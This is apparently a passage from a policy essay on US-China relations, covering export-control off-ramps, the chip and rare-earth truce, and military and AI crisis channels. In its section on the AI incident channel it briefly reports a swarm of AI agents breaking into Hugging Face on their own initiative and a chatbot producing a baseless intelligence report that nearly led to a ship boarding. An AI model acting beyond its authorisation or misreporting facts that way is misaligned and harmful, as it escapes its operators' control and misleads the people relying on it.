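Sullivan later described a more limited policy in a 2026 interview with The Wire China, saying the theory had been not to sell chips just one generation behind the best. He also said that his slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies, was partly a way to show Beijing that Washington could go further and had chosen not to. He thought this was why China's early retaliation, over metals such as gallium and germanium, was manageable. That is a kind of assurance, though it concerns how far the controls will spread and not how they might end. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim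 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also describes the trend since 2022 as steady expansion "in fits and starts".

### An off-ramp that worked

On the day it issued the chip rules, BIS also adopted a policy for the Unverified List that came much closer to setting conditions for lifting restrictions. The list names foreign companies and institutions whose legitimacy American officials have been unable to confirm. Officials try to confirm it through an end-use check, usually a visit to see that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and serve the stated purpose. In China they need the government's help to arrange a check, and before October 2022 they often waited a long time for one.

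Being on the list is a nuisance more than a ban. American suppliers can't use licence exceptions for a listed buyer. For goods that need no licence, they must first get a signed statement from the buyer. The Entity List is far worse, and the new policy, which Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes, connected the two with deadlines:

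1. BIS requests an end-use check.
2. If the host government's inaction has prevented the check after 60 days, BIS begins to put the company on the Unverified List.
3. If the inaction lasts another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.
4. If officials complete a check and are satisfied, the company comes off the Unverified List.

For companies already on the list, the second period began on 7 October 2022, so it ended on 6 December. On 7 October, BIS also added 31 Chinese names to the list and removed nine. The additions included Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese memory-chip maker, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022).

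Beijing began to schedule checks. On 16 December the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took 26 Chinese names off the Unverified List after successful checks, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). The same rule moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow had kept preventing checks. In August 2023 BIS removed another 33 names, 27 of them Chinese. Its *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) directly credits the policy with getting the checks scheduled. Diplomacy may have influenced the timing, since the announcement came six days before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo arrived in Beijing, but the companies had still passed their checks.

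The Unverified List policy had nearly all the parts of an export control with stated conditions for lifting it. It addressed the risk that a buyer would pass American goods to somebody else. Beijing could meet the condition by arranging a visit, and American officials saw the result firsthand. A single official, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, decided on removals, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2023). The Russian cases showed that the threat was real.

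The December 2022 rule warned that removal from the Unverified List did not rule out later action, including a place on the Entity List. One rule took Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes lithography machines, off the Unverified List because officials had verified that it was legitimate. Another rule, effective the same day, put both it and YMTC on the Entity List for reasons unrelated to missed checks. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was listed for acquiring American goods in support of China's military. YMTC was listed because of a risk that it would pass goods to Huawei and the surveillance company Hikvision, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022).

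Those listings may have been right on the evidence, since a company can be where it claims to be and still work for the army. But the two companies with the most at stake in the chip rivalry benefited least from the process for leaving the Unverified List, which mostly helped universities, optics firms and makers of industrial equipment. Akin Gump also pointed out that BIS had not said which companies were on the list because of Beijing's inaction, so some could not tell whether the deadline applied to them. The list also kept changing, with BIS adding 13 more Chinese names in December 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023).

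Beijing also had to do very little. Arranging a factory visit takes some staff time and is a little embarrassing for the ministry involved. Washington would have to ask for much more before lifting controls on the best AI chips.

### Four possible conditions

Verified civilian use is the most obvious condition for lifting export controls, but inspectors who verify what a chip is doing on the day they visit learn little about who will later use the models trained on it. Under this condition, Washington would sell chips to Chinese buyers who could show that no military work ran on them. This would address the harm named in the rules and signal that Washington objected to Chinese weapons and not to Chinese growth. However, a civilian company can train a model in a civilian data centre and pass every inspection, and the armed forces can then adopt the model. This already happens. DeepSeek trains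 on American hardware, and its models appear repeatedly in Chinese military purchasing documents, according to Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

Chip location checks would deal with smuggling. A chip replies to a coded message from a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 4-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 400 kilometres. Someone hiding a chip can delay the reply but can't speed it up, unless they extract the chip's secret key and reply from somewhere else. It is easier to leave the chip in a permitted location and rent it over the internet to a user who isn't allowed to have it.

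Location checks would signal that Washington could tolerate chip sales it was able to track, but Beijing might find them more sinister than reassuring. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips.

Conditions based on AI safety would instead signal that Washington fears dangerous AI whoever builds it. Washington might ask China, for example, to have its strongest models tested before release or to report serious incidents. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks Beijing has its own reasons to want such rules. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from May 2026, she writes that Anthropic's Mythos model made Chinese officials worry about American cyber tools that China could not get. But a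 laboratory can publish a safety policy and ignore it, or submit one model for testing while it develops another in private. American companies would also have to accept the same rules, or the condition would look like a way to hold back competitors.

The fourth possibility, restraint around Taiwan, fits the purpose of these proposals best but has the worst problems. Taiwan's daily counts of Chinese aircraft and ships would make restraint easy to observe, and the condition would make clear to Beijing that access to chips depends on peace. But it would also give Beijing a reason to increase military pressure so that it could later trade a reduction for chips. If Washington offered chips for halving the number of flights, Beijing could double them one year and get the chips the next by returning to normal. Taipei would see Washington bargaining over Taiwan's safety with chips made in Taiwan's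 own factories. Officially linking the two subjects, which Washington has so far avoided, would also support China's charge that the controls were about Taiwan all along.

All four also have a timing problem. China can resume flights, close a data centre to inspectors or drop a safety rule within a day, but Washington can't recall a chip after delivery, and the chip will be useful for years. This is a reason to keep shipments small and licences short, but doing so would also make China doubt that the relief will last.

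### How Washington actually eased the controls

The American government did loosen its controls in 2025 and 2026, but not on terms of this kind. The main steps, with the Chinese measures that went with them, were these:

| Restriction | How it eased | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | In July 2025 Washington agreed to grant licences, and later took 15% of the revenue | China had restricted rare earth magnets, and the two sides had made a trade deal |
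| US "affiliates rule", September 2025, extending blacklists to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Suspended for a year from November 2025, then to 10 January 2027 | In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths |
| China's October 2025 rare earth controls | Suspended for a year, then for two more months | Washington agreed to suspend the affiliates rule |
| China's ban on selling the US gallium, germanium and antimony, December 2024 | Suspended in November 2025, now to 27 January 2027 | The same trade truce |
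| US ban in practice on Nvidia's H200 | In December 2025 Trump allowed sales, for 25% of the revenue | The truce, and lobbying by Nvidia |

Rare earths are metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 sales were part of the trade deal over magnets. Washington did not say in any of these cases that China had changed how it used chips.

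The H200 rule that BIS issued in January 2026 contained conditions. An American laboratory had to test the chips, buyers had to show that they had security procedures, and China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers. These are sensible terms for a sale, but they bind the seller and the buyer, and Beijing could do nothing to improve them. The revenue share also weakened the first part of any off-ramp, because a harm seems less serious if Washington will overlook it for 25% of the revenue.

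Some invented numbers show why easing controls under pressure makes it harder to offer relief on stated terms. Suppose Beijing gains 30 from relief, loses 10 by meeting the American condition, and loses 5 by retaliating. Let *p* be the chance that compliance brings lasting relief, and *s* the chance that retaliation does. Complying is then worth 30*p* − 10 and retaliating 30*s* − 5. If both chances are 0.6, complying is worth 8 and retaliating 13. Beijing does better to comply only if *p* exceeds *s* by more than one sixth. Each time Washington gives way to pressure, *s* rises, and American promises of relief must become more reliable by the same amount to keep compliance equally attractive relative to retaliation.

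Sullivan told The Wire China that by repeatedly saying how much it feared a cut-off of rare earths, the administration led Beijing to conclude that it "holds the high cards". Washington may also have learned that restrictions can provide leverage, since its own gave it things to trade. In *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026), Chinese experts urged the United States to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

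The truce has been more durable than that would suggest. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend it to 10 January 2027 (Li, *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on 9 November. The same day, China extended its pauses on rare earth curbs (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026) and on controls against 16 American organisations (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). This can work without trust because each government can restart its own measures if the other does. But the extensions last two months at a time, which is too short to justify building a factory or concluding that a rival has given up on containment.

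The truce didn't stop new controls either. On 16 November BIS filed a rule on remote access to close a gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. A supplier needs a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing did not end the truce in response, and on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and the other metals, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

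Washington relaxed its controls by approving the H200, but Chinese officials held up imports for months. The BIS chief, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But in July 2026 he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences came in August. Most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle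 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) said that Beijing wanted the H200 to ease a shortage temporarily and was still aiming for self-sufficiency. A government would act this way if it expected Washington to change its mind, but also if it wanted its own chip industry in any case, so the episode can't show that a firmer American promise would have made a difference.

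### Do governments believe promises of relief?

Research on economic sanctions gives some reason for doubt. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Daniel Drezner argued that governments are quickest to sanction their adversaries and get the smallest concessions from them. A target that expects more conflicts with the same opponent worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), Reid Pauly argues that the steps a state takes to make its threats believable can make its promise to spare a compliant target less believable, and uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme as a case.

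Iran is the example officials in Beijing are most likely to have in mind. In the 2015 nuclear deal, it accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. Trump still withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions. His complaints included Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, which the deal did not cover. Even before he withdrew, many large European banks had stayed away from Iran because other American sanctions remained in force.

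An older case is the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main target was the Soviet Union's limits on Jewish emigration. The condition was clear, and Moscow eventually met it. President Clinton found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress did not lift the restriction for Russia until 2012, and the law that lifted it also imposed new sanctions over human rights.

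Governments have sometimes made promised relief credible by putting it out of the sanctioning state's reach. To end the hostage crisis in Tehran in January 1981, the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England under Algeria's control. Algeria released the money when the hostages left Iran, so neither side had to rely on the other's word. Washington similarly can't take back chips that are already in a Chinese data centre, which makes them the most believable relief it could offer and the most harmful to US interests if China cheats. A licence that Washington can cancel is safer to give, but worth less to a government deciding whether to comply.

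### The case for keeping the controls

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who co-wrote the article on Taiwan's chip factories as a target, argued in June 2026 against relaxing the controls at all. Supporters of chip sales say that they keep China dependent on American technology and that restrictions push it to build its own. Bresnick replies that China is doing both things at once:

1. China decided more than a decade ago that relying on foreign chips was dangerous, and it spends tens of billions of dollars on its own industry. It has told data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers.
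2. It will go on doing this whatever Washington sells, because it knows that Washington could cut it off at any time. Strict controls therefore do little to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency.
3. For now it can't make enough good chips. Huawei was expected to produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, with less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce.
4. The armed forces want the chips. A study of thousands of Chinese military purchasing documents found requests for AI to guide drone swarms, combine sensor data, support commanders' decisions and possibly track American submarines. Some asked for American-designed chips.
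5. Selling chips therefore helps both halves of China's strategy, while withholding them delays its military AI.

He acknowledges that the controls are limited because smuggling is widespread and many military uses, particularly image recognition, don't need advanced chips. He calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time.

Paul Triolo made the best case on the other side a month earlier, in the DigiChina forum. He wrote that every control invites retaliation, and that every retaliation does wider damage to companies, allies and supply chains. Washington can't fix its dependence on Chinese rare earths quickly or painlessly. If he is right, Washington should weigh the delay to China's military AI against the harm China can do in return, including to American weapons production. Bresnick mentions that rare earths frightened the administration but does not weigh the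 harm from retaliation.

Bresnick's second step can also support the opposite conclusion. If Beijing expects Washington to cut it off whatever China does, the controls may delay improvements to the Chinese army's equipment, but they give Beijing no reason to behave better, over Taiwan or anything else. Someone who thinks an attack on Taiwan is a greater danger than a somewhat better-equipped Chinese army could reasonably accept a shorter delay in exchange for some influence over how China uses its forces.

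But that trade requires Beijing to believe the offer, and the record since 2022 gives it little reason to. The main advantage of Bresnick's argument is that it doesn't depend on Beijing's trust. For the most powerful chips and the machines that make them, his side currently has the stronger case. Saying openly that these controls have no planned end would do less harm than setting conditions for lifting them that changed whenever China came close to meeting them.

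Lesser restrictions are more promising. Washington could offer relief on blacklist entries, the affiliates rule or rented computing power, and withdraw it if China broke the terms. Rented access looks especially suitable because the operator of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer in an afternoon, and the November 2026 rule already lets BIS grant or refuse licences. The bureau could publish what a Chinese company, or Beijing, would have to do to get one. But a customer that had already trained a model on rented chips and copied it home would still have the model after losing access.

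## What can crisis channels between the two militaries prevent?

Crisis channels are the agreed communication lines and meetings that the two sides use to talk during an incident. They demand less of both governments than easing export controls does, because neither side has to give up chips, weapons or claims. Military specialists have wanted better channels since the 1990s, mostly because American and Chinese ships and aircraft keep meeting at close range. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is a much newer idea.

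Crisis channels can do a good deal to prevent an accidental war over Taiwan, in which a collision or a misread exercise sets off responses that nobody planned. They can do very little to prevent a war if Beijing has decided to fight.

### How a phone call could stop an accidental war

Suppose a Chinese fighter and an American patrol aircraft collide over the Taiwan Strait during a large Chinese exercise, and both crash. If the two militaries don't talk, events could go like this:

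1. Each command receives a partial report from its own forces, which probably blames the other pilot.
2. Each raises the readiness of nearby units in case the crash was the start of an attack.
3. Each sees the other side getting ready, and takes this as confirmation.
4. Both send armed ships to search for survivors in the same small area of sea.
5. The news gets out, people at home demand a response, and backing down becomes harder by the hour.

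A call can interrupt this at several points. An officer can say that nobody ordered the collision and that the other aircraft in the area are returning to base. The two sides can divide up the search area. Their leaders can tell the public that an investigation is under way, which gives them a few days to wait without looking weak.

For a crisis call to work, the person who answers must have the authority to say something useful, and the caller must offer more than good intentions. A denial such as "We didn't mean it" conveys little information. It is more useful to say "Our ships will be east of this line by six o'clock," because the other side can check that on radar.

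A misread exercise is harder to clear up over a crisis channel. China's exercises around Taiwan rehearse a blockade, and a real blockade could begin as an exercise, so an attacker would also give the assurance that it was only a drill. Under a 2014 memorandum, the two militaries may notify each other of major military activities, but they are not required to.

The best example of a successful crisis call comes from the end of Trump's first term. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, on 30 October to tell him that no attack was coming. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls. Perhaps there would have been no conflict without them, but they let an American officer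 tell a frightened rival, in effect, that the United States would not attack if China held back. Schelling considered this kind of assurance half of a deterrent threat, and thought governments forget it.

### Why it does little about a deliberate war

If Xi had already decided to take Taiwan, there would be no misunderstanding for a call to clear up, and his officers might keep answering the phone to preserve surprise. In December 1979, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter sent Leonid Brezhnev a protest over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although its president had been killed around the time they arrived. The invasion continued despite this exchange.

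A channel could still be somewhat useful before and during such a war. Washington could use it to send a private warning, which Beijing might find easier to heed than a public one, and the two sides could use it to limit the fighting or end it. But the earlier examples depended on Beijing's estimate that Taiwan would separate permanently. A channel does not change that estimate by itself, because an assurance sent this way will persuade Beijing only if Beijing already has other reasons to believe it.

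Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance each year of a serious collision, and that one collision in 20 would lead to war without a working channel but only one in 50 with it. The channel then cuts the yearly risk of accidental war from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the risk of deliberate war is 2% a year, the total falls from about 2.5% to about 2.2%. That reduction is well worth some meetings and a telephone line, even though most of the risk remains.

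The benefit of these channels also depends on how often accidents lead to war. It is somewhat reassuring that American and Chinese forces did not fight after an earlier fatal collision, even though their channels hardly worked at the time.

### The existing channels

| Channel | Since | Who talks | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Naval and air officers, in regular or special meetings | Reviewing encounters at sea and in the air |
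| Defence telephone link | 2008 | Defence ministers and senior officers | Direct calls on a secure line |
| Rules of behaviour for encounters | 2014, with an annex on aircraft in 2015 | Crews of ships and aircraft | Signals, manoeuvres and safe distances |
| Crisis Communications Working Group, now "and Prevention" | 2020 | Mid-level defence officials | Agreeing on how to communicate in a crisis |
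| Theatre commander talks | First held in 2024 | The head of US Indo-Pacific Command and a Chinese regional commander | Operations in the area each of them runs |

The newest channel, calls between theatre commanders, has a gap for a Taiwan crisis. Admiral Samuel Paparo held the first call in September 2024 with General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea, rather than with the Eastern Theatre Command, which would run operations against Taiwan.

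### What happened when someone called

Communication between Washington and Beijing failed badly in May 1999, before most of these channels existed. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Clinton until a week later, although a direct line between the two presidents had been in place for about a year.

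On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China detained its 24 crew members. American officials called Chinese officers they knew, but nobody answered. About twelve hours passed before a senior Chinese diplomat met the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific. China released the crew after eleven days, in return for a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. The two sides held a special meeting under the 1998 maritime agreement in September, five months after the crisis ended.

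The silence was probably deliberate. In China's system, a general who answers the phone before the party leadership has decided what happened risks his career. Better equipment wouldn't solve this problem, and Eikenberry sees a version of it in both capitals. Washington and Beijing increasingly run their relations from the top down, which he thinks would go badly in a crisis that required clear information and many offices working together.

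A crisis line is of little use if one side will answer only when relations are calm. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and three days later China cancelled planned talks between theatre commanders, the yearly defence policy talks and meetings under the maritime agreement. It did not formally cancel the defence telephone link. But in February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and Beijing refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's immediate request for a call. China's defence ministry later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

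According to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024), Chinese forces became more aggressive towards American forces after Pelosi's trip, and it took Biden and Xi's November 2023 summit in California to stop risky intercepts of American aircraft and restart military talks. The Pentagon had counted more than 180 of these intercepts in the two years before the summit, more than in the whole previous decade.

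The talks resumed and Chinese pilots began flying more safely at the same time, after the same meeting. It is more likely that Chinese leaders decided on both changes than that the talks made the flying safer. Their pilots could evidently fly safely when told to, whether or not officers on the two sides were discussing it.

In November 2024, Defense Minister Dong Jun declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. A senior American official doubted that this was sincere, and told Robertson and other reporters that Beijing had earlier given sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit as reasons. Some military contacts continued after the refusal. The maritime group met in April and November 2025, and that November Dong agreed with Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, to set up further military channels.

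### The memorandum of 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States said that their militaries would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than the two presidents' personal diplomacy.

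The working group on crisis communications then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reproduces the American account. According to that account, Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau head in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, led the talks. They agreed on the importance of "practical communication measures" and discussed additional channels. The American account calls the meeting annual. China's defence ministry counted it as the fourth, according to Global Times (2026), although a working group with nearly the same name first met in 2020.

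These are the right people to draft procedures, but neither could stop a crisis. The ministry's spokesperson, Chen Xi, was asked on 13 November about reports that the US defence secretary and the American commander in the Pacific might soon visit China. Chen said only that the two defence establishments were keeping up dialogue at different levels.

The governments were trying to agree on the memorandum before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, wrote that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks. If this is right, the delay came from Washington rather than Beijing, which is unusual for these channels. By early December neither government had announced a signing. The next natural occasion for one is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the presidents plan to meet again.

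Nobody outside the two governments can yet say whether the memorandum would add much. Eikenberry offers a list of principles to judge it by:

- There should be several channels, so that one failure doesn't end contact.
- Messages should be clear, timely and open.
- Both sides should test the lines regularly.
- They should have a common vocabulary and standard procedures.

He adds that serious talks will begin only if both presidents explicitly support them. The September agreement provided that support, at least on paper. Given the record, testing the channels may matter most. A duty officer who has answered a routine test every week is more likely to answer in a crisis, and Washington would soon notice if he stopped answering the tests.

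### The channel for AI incidents

The AI channel runs between economic officials, not the militaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI, held under the two countries' arrangements for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese state broadcaster CCTV named He and Bessent as the two leads.

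The short statements that followed the summit show that the two sides have not yet settled on a common name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both versions. The White House, using Trump's preferred name for AI, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text uses "AI" in both places. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House maintained the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence".

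Bessent said in November that either country should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents, the Russian agency Sputnik reported. He had earlier spoken of incidents that could threaten national security. But public documents do not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

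Chinese negotiators hoped to settle some of this at the next meeting. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account run by Chinese state media, lists what they wanted to discuss:

- what makes a risk "major", and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens if one side fails to report

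The two governments had planned that meeting for November. On 8 October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when it would take place and how senior the officials would be, and the spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department, according to the newspaper Beijing Daily. On 24 November Gilad Abiri still described the meeting as due that month in an article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin. By early December neither government had announced that it had taken place. AI did come up in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle leaves the questions about the channel open.

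A crisis channel might cover events like one in July 2026, when a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own initiative. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing could have mistaken it for an American attack, and a quick message that a company had lost control of its software might have prevented retaliation. But the message would be hard to verify, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. Technical evidence, such as the agents' logs, would make it more believable, but an AI company would hate to give those records to a rival. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan left out the private sector, and he doubted that it would reduce competition much.

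The channel would probably not have covered an incident that could have led to shots at sea. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, the Chinese commentator 王智远 (2026) retells a CNN report of 18 September 2026 that an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment on the story.

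The Americans could not have sent an alert about this mistake while they believed the report, and once they learned it was wrong, there was no emergency. If they had boarded the ship, Beijing would have needed to reach the US military, because the Treasury could not have told the boarding party to leave. The same problems would arise with a similar error over Taiwan, such as an AI system mistaking a fishing fleet for an invasion force. The AI channel would therefore need a connection to the military one, which the published texts do not provide for.

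Lonergan regards the AI dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and usually non-binding steps that make a rival's conduct easier to see and predict. They include no verification or enforcement, and they would not slow AI development or change who is ahead. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks it is useful that the channel requires so little, since the two sides need only admit that they are both vulnerable, not trust each other. But requiring so little also makes the agreement a weak signal of good intentions. An alert that embarrassed Washington would give Beijing better evidence. If Washington had disclosed the cargo ship incident itself, before CNN did, Chinese officials would have had some reason to take its next warning seriously.

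### What the Cold War versions achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. The American and Soviet governments signed a hotline agreement in June 1963. It provided for teleprinters rather than telephones because a written message leaves less room for mistranslation and gives the reader time to think.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first used seriously in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. Israel said the attack was a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going only to help the ship. This prevented a possible misunderstanding, because the Soviet fleet nearby could have taken the aircraft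 for an attack on Egypt. Two days later the Soviet premier used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance. The threat arrived faster than it would have before the hotline existed, and Johnson moved his own fleet closer to Syria.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement worked at a lower level, between ship captains. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required both navies to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Officers of the two navies met every year, with little publicity, to review complaints.

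By a widely repeated estimate, dangerous incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1983. Better relations in the early 1970s might explain some of the fall. But by 1983 relations were as bad as at any time since the Cuban crisis, and incidents had not returned to their old level, which is decent evidence that the rules themselves made a difference.

The agreement failed where the two sides disagreed about whether a ship should be there at all. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed, to assert their right to do so. Soviet ships deliberately bumped them, although everyone involved knew the safety rules. The problem eased after the governments agreed in 1989 on how to interpret the law on such passages.

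Eikenberry explains that China has long held that the best way to prevent accidents is for US forces to stay away from its coast and the seas it claims, while Washington insists on operating wherever international law allows. The 2014 rules of behaviour resemble the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, but they did not stop a Chinese destroyer from cutting about 150 yards in front of an American one in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023. The next day China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the way to avoid such incidents was for other countries to keep their ships and aircraft away.

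### Do safety rules encourage the patrols?

Beijing therefore tends to see agreeing to discuss accident avoidance as accepting that the patrols may continue. Chinese officials have compared it to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. The comparison has some logic, since people take more risks when they feel protected.

In the earlier example, a working channel reduced the chance that a collision leads to war from one in 20 to one in 50. The channel would do more harm than good only if collisions became more than two and a half times as frequent. A telephone line seems very unlikely to lead the US Navy to expand its patrols that much, because the Navy decides on patrols for other reasons and has fewer ships than it wants.

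Beijing is also reluctant because the danger of a collision helps it put pressure on American forces, which the seat belt comparison leaves out. American captains who are nervous in the strait may keep further away, and China would lose this advantage if rules made encounters safe. The Soviet Union had less to lose from safety rules because the Soviet and American navies followed each other around the world, and each suffered from the other's recklessness. But American forces patrol near China far more often than Chinese forces patrol near the United States. As China's navy sails further from home, it will have more to gain from such rules.

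Eikenberry suggests holding separate but linked talks on accident prevention, where China could raise its objections to the patrols. Washington could attend without giving up its legal position, so the talks would be an easy way to find out whether Beijing's objections are sincere.

### Cutting the line as a punishment

China has often broken off military contacts to show displeasure, including after large arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. American officials admit that the talks accomplish little in themselves, as Robertson reports, but argue that the world's most powerful militaries should speak regularly. This makes suspending the talks a convenient penalty for Beijing, which loses little by stopping them and can count on Washington to ask for them back. The United States has occasionally done the same. After the 2001 collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut off most contacts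 with the Chinese military.

A channel may be unavailable when it is most needed, because Beijing suspends talks in response to the same events that bring on a crisis over Taiwan. The most likely next test is the $14 billion arms package that Trump has been holding back. If he approves it, China could refuse to sign the memorandum, or suspend it a week after signing.

Washington could make suspending military contacts a less attractive penalty for Beijing by pressing less for ministers' meetings, which are mostly ceremonial, and concentrating on the emergency line and contacts between naval officers. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement survived several bad years this way, though politics disrupted its annual meeting in 1985. The memorandum could also state that the emergency line stays open when other contacts stop. Beijing could still break that promise, but it could no longer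 present ignoring the line as an ordinary diplomatic protest.

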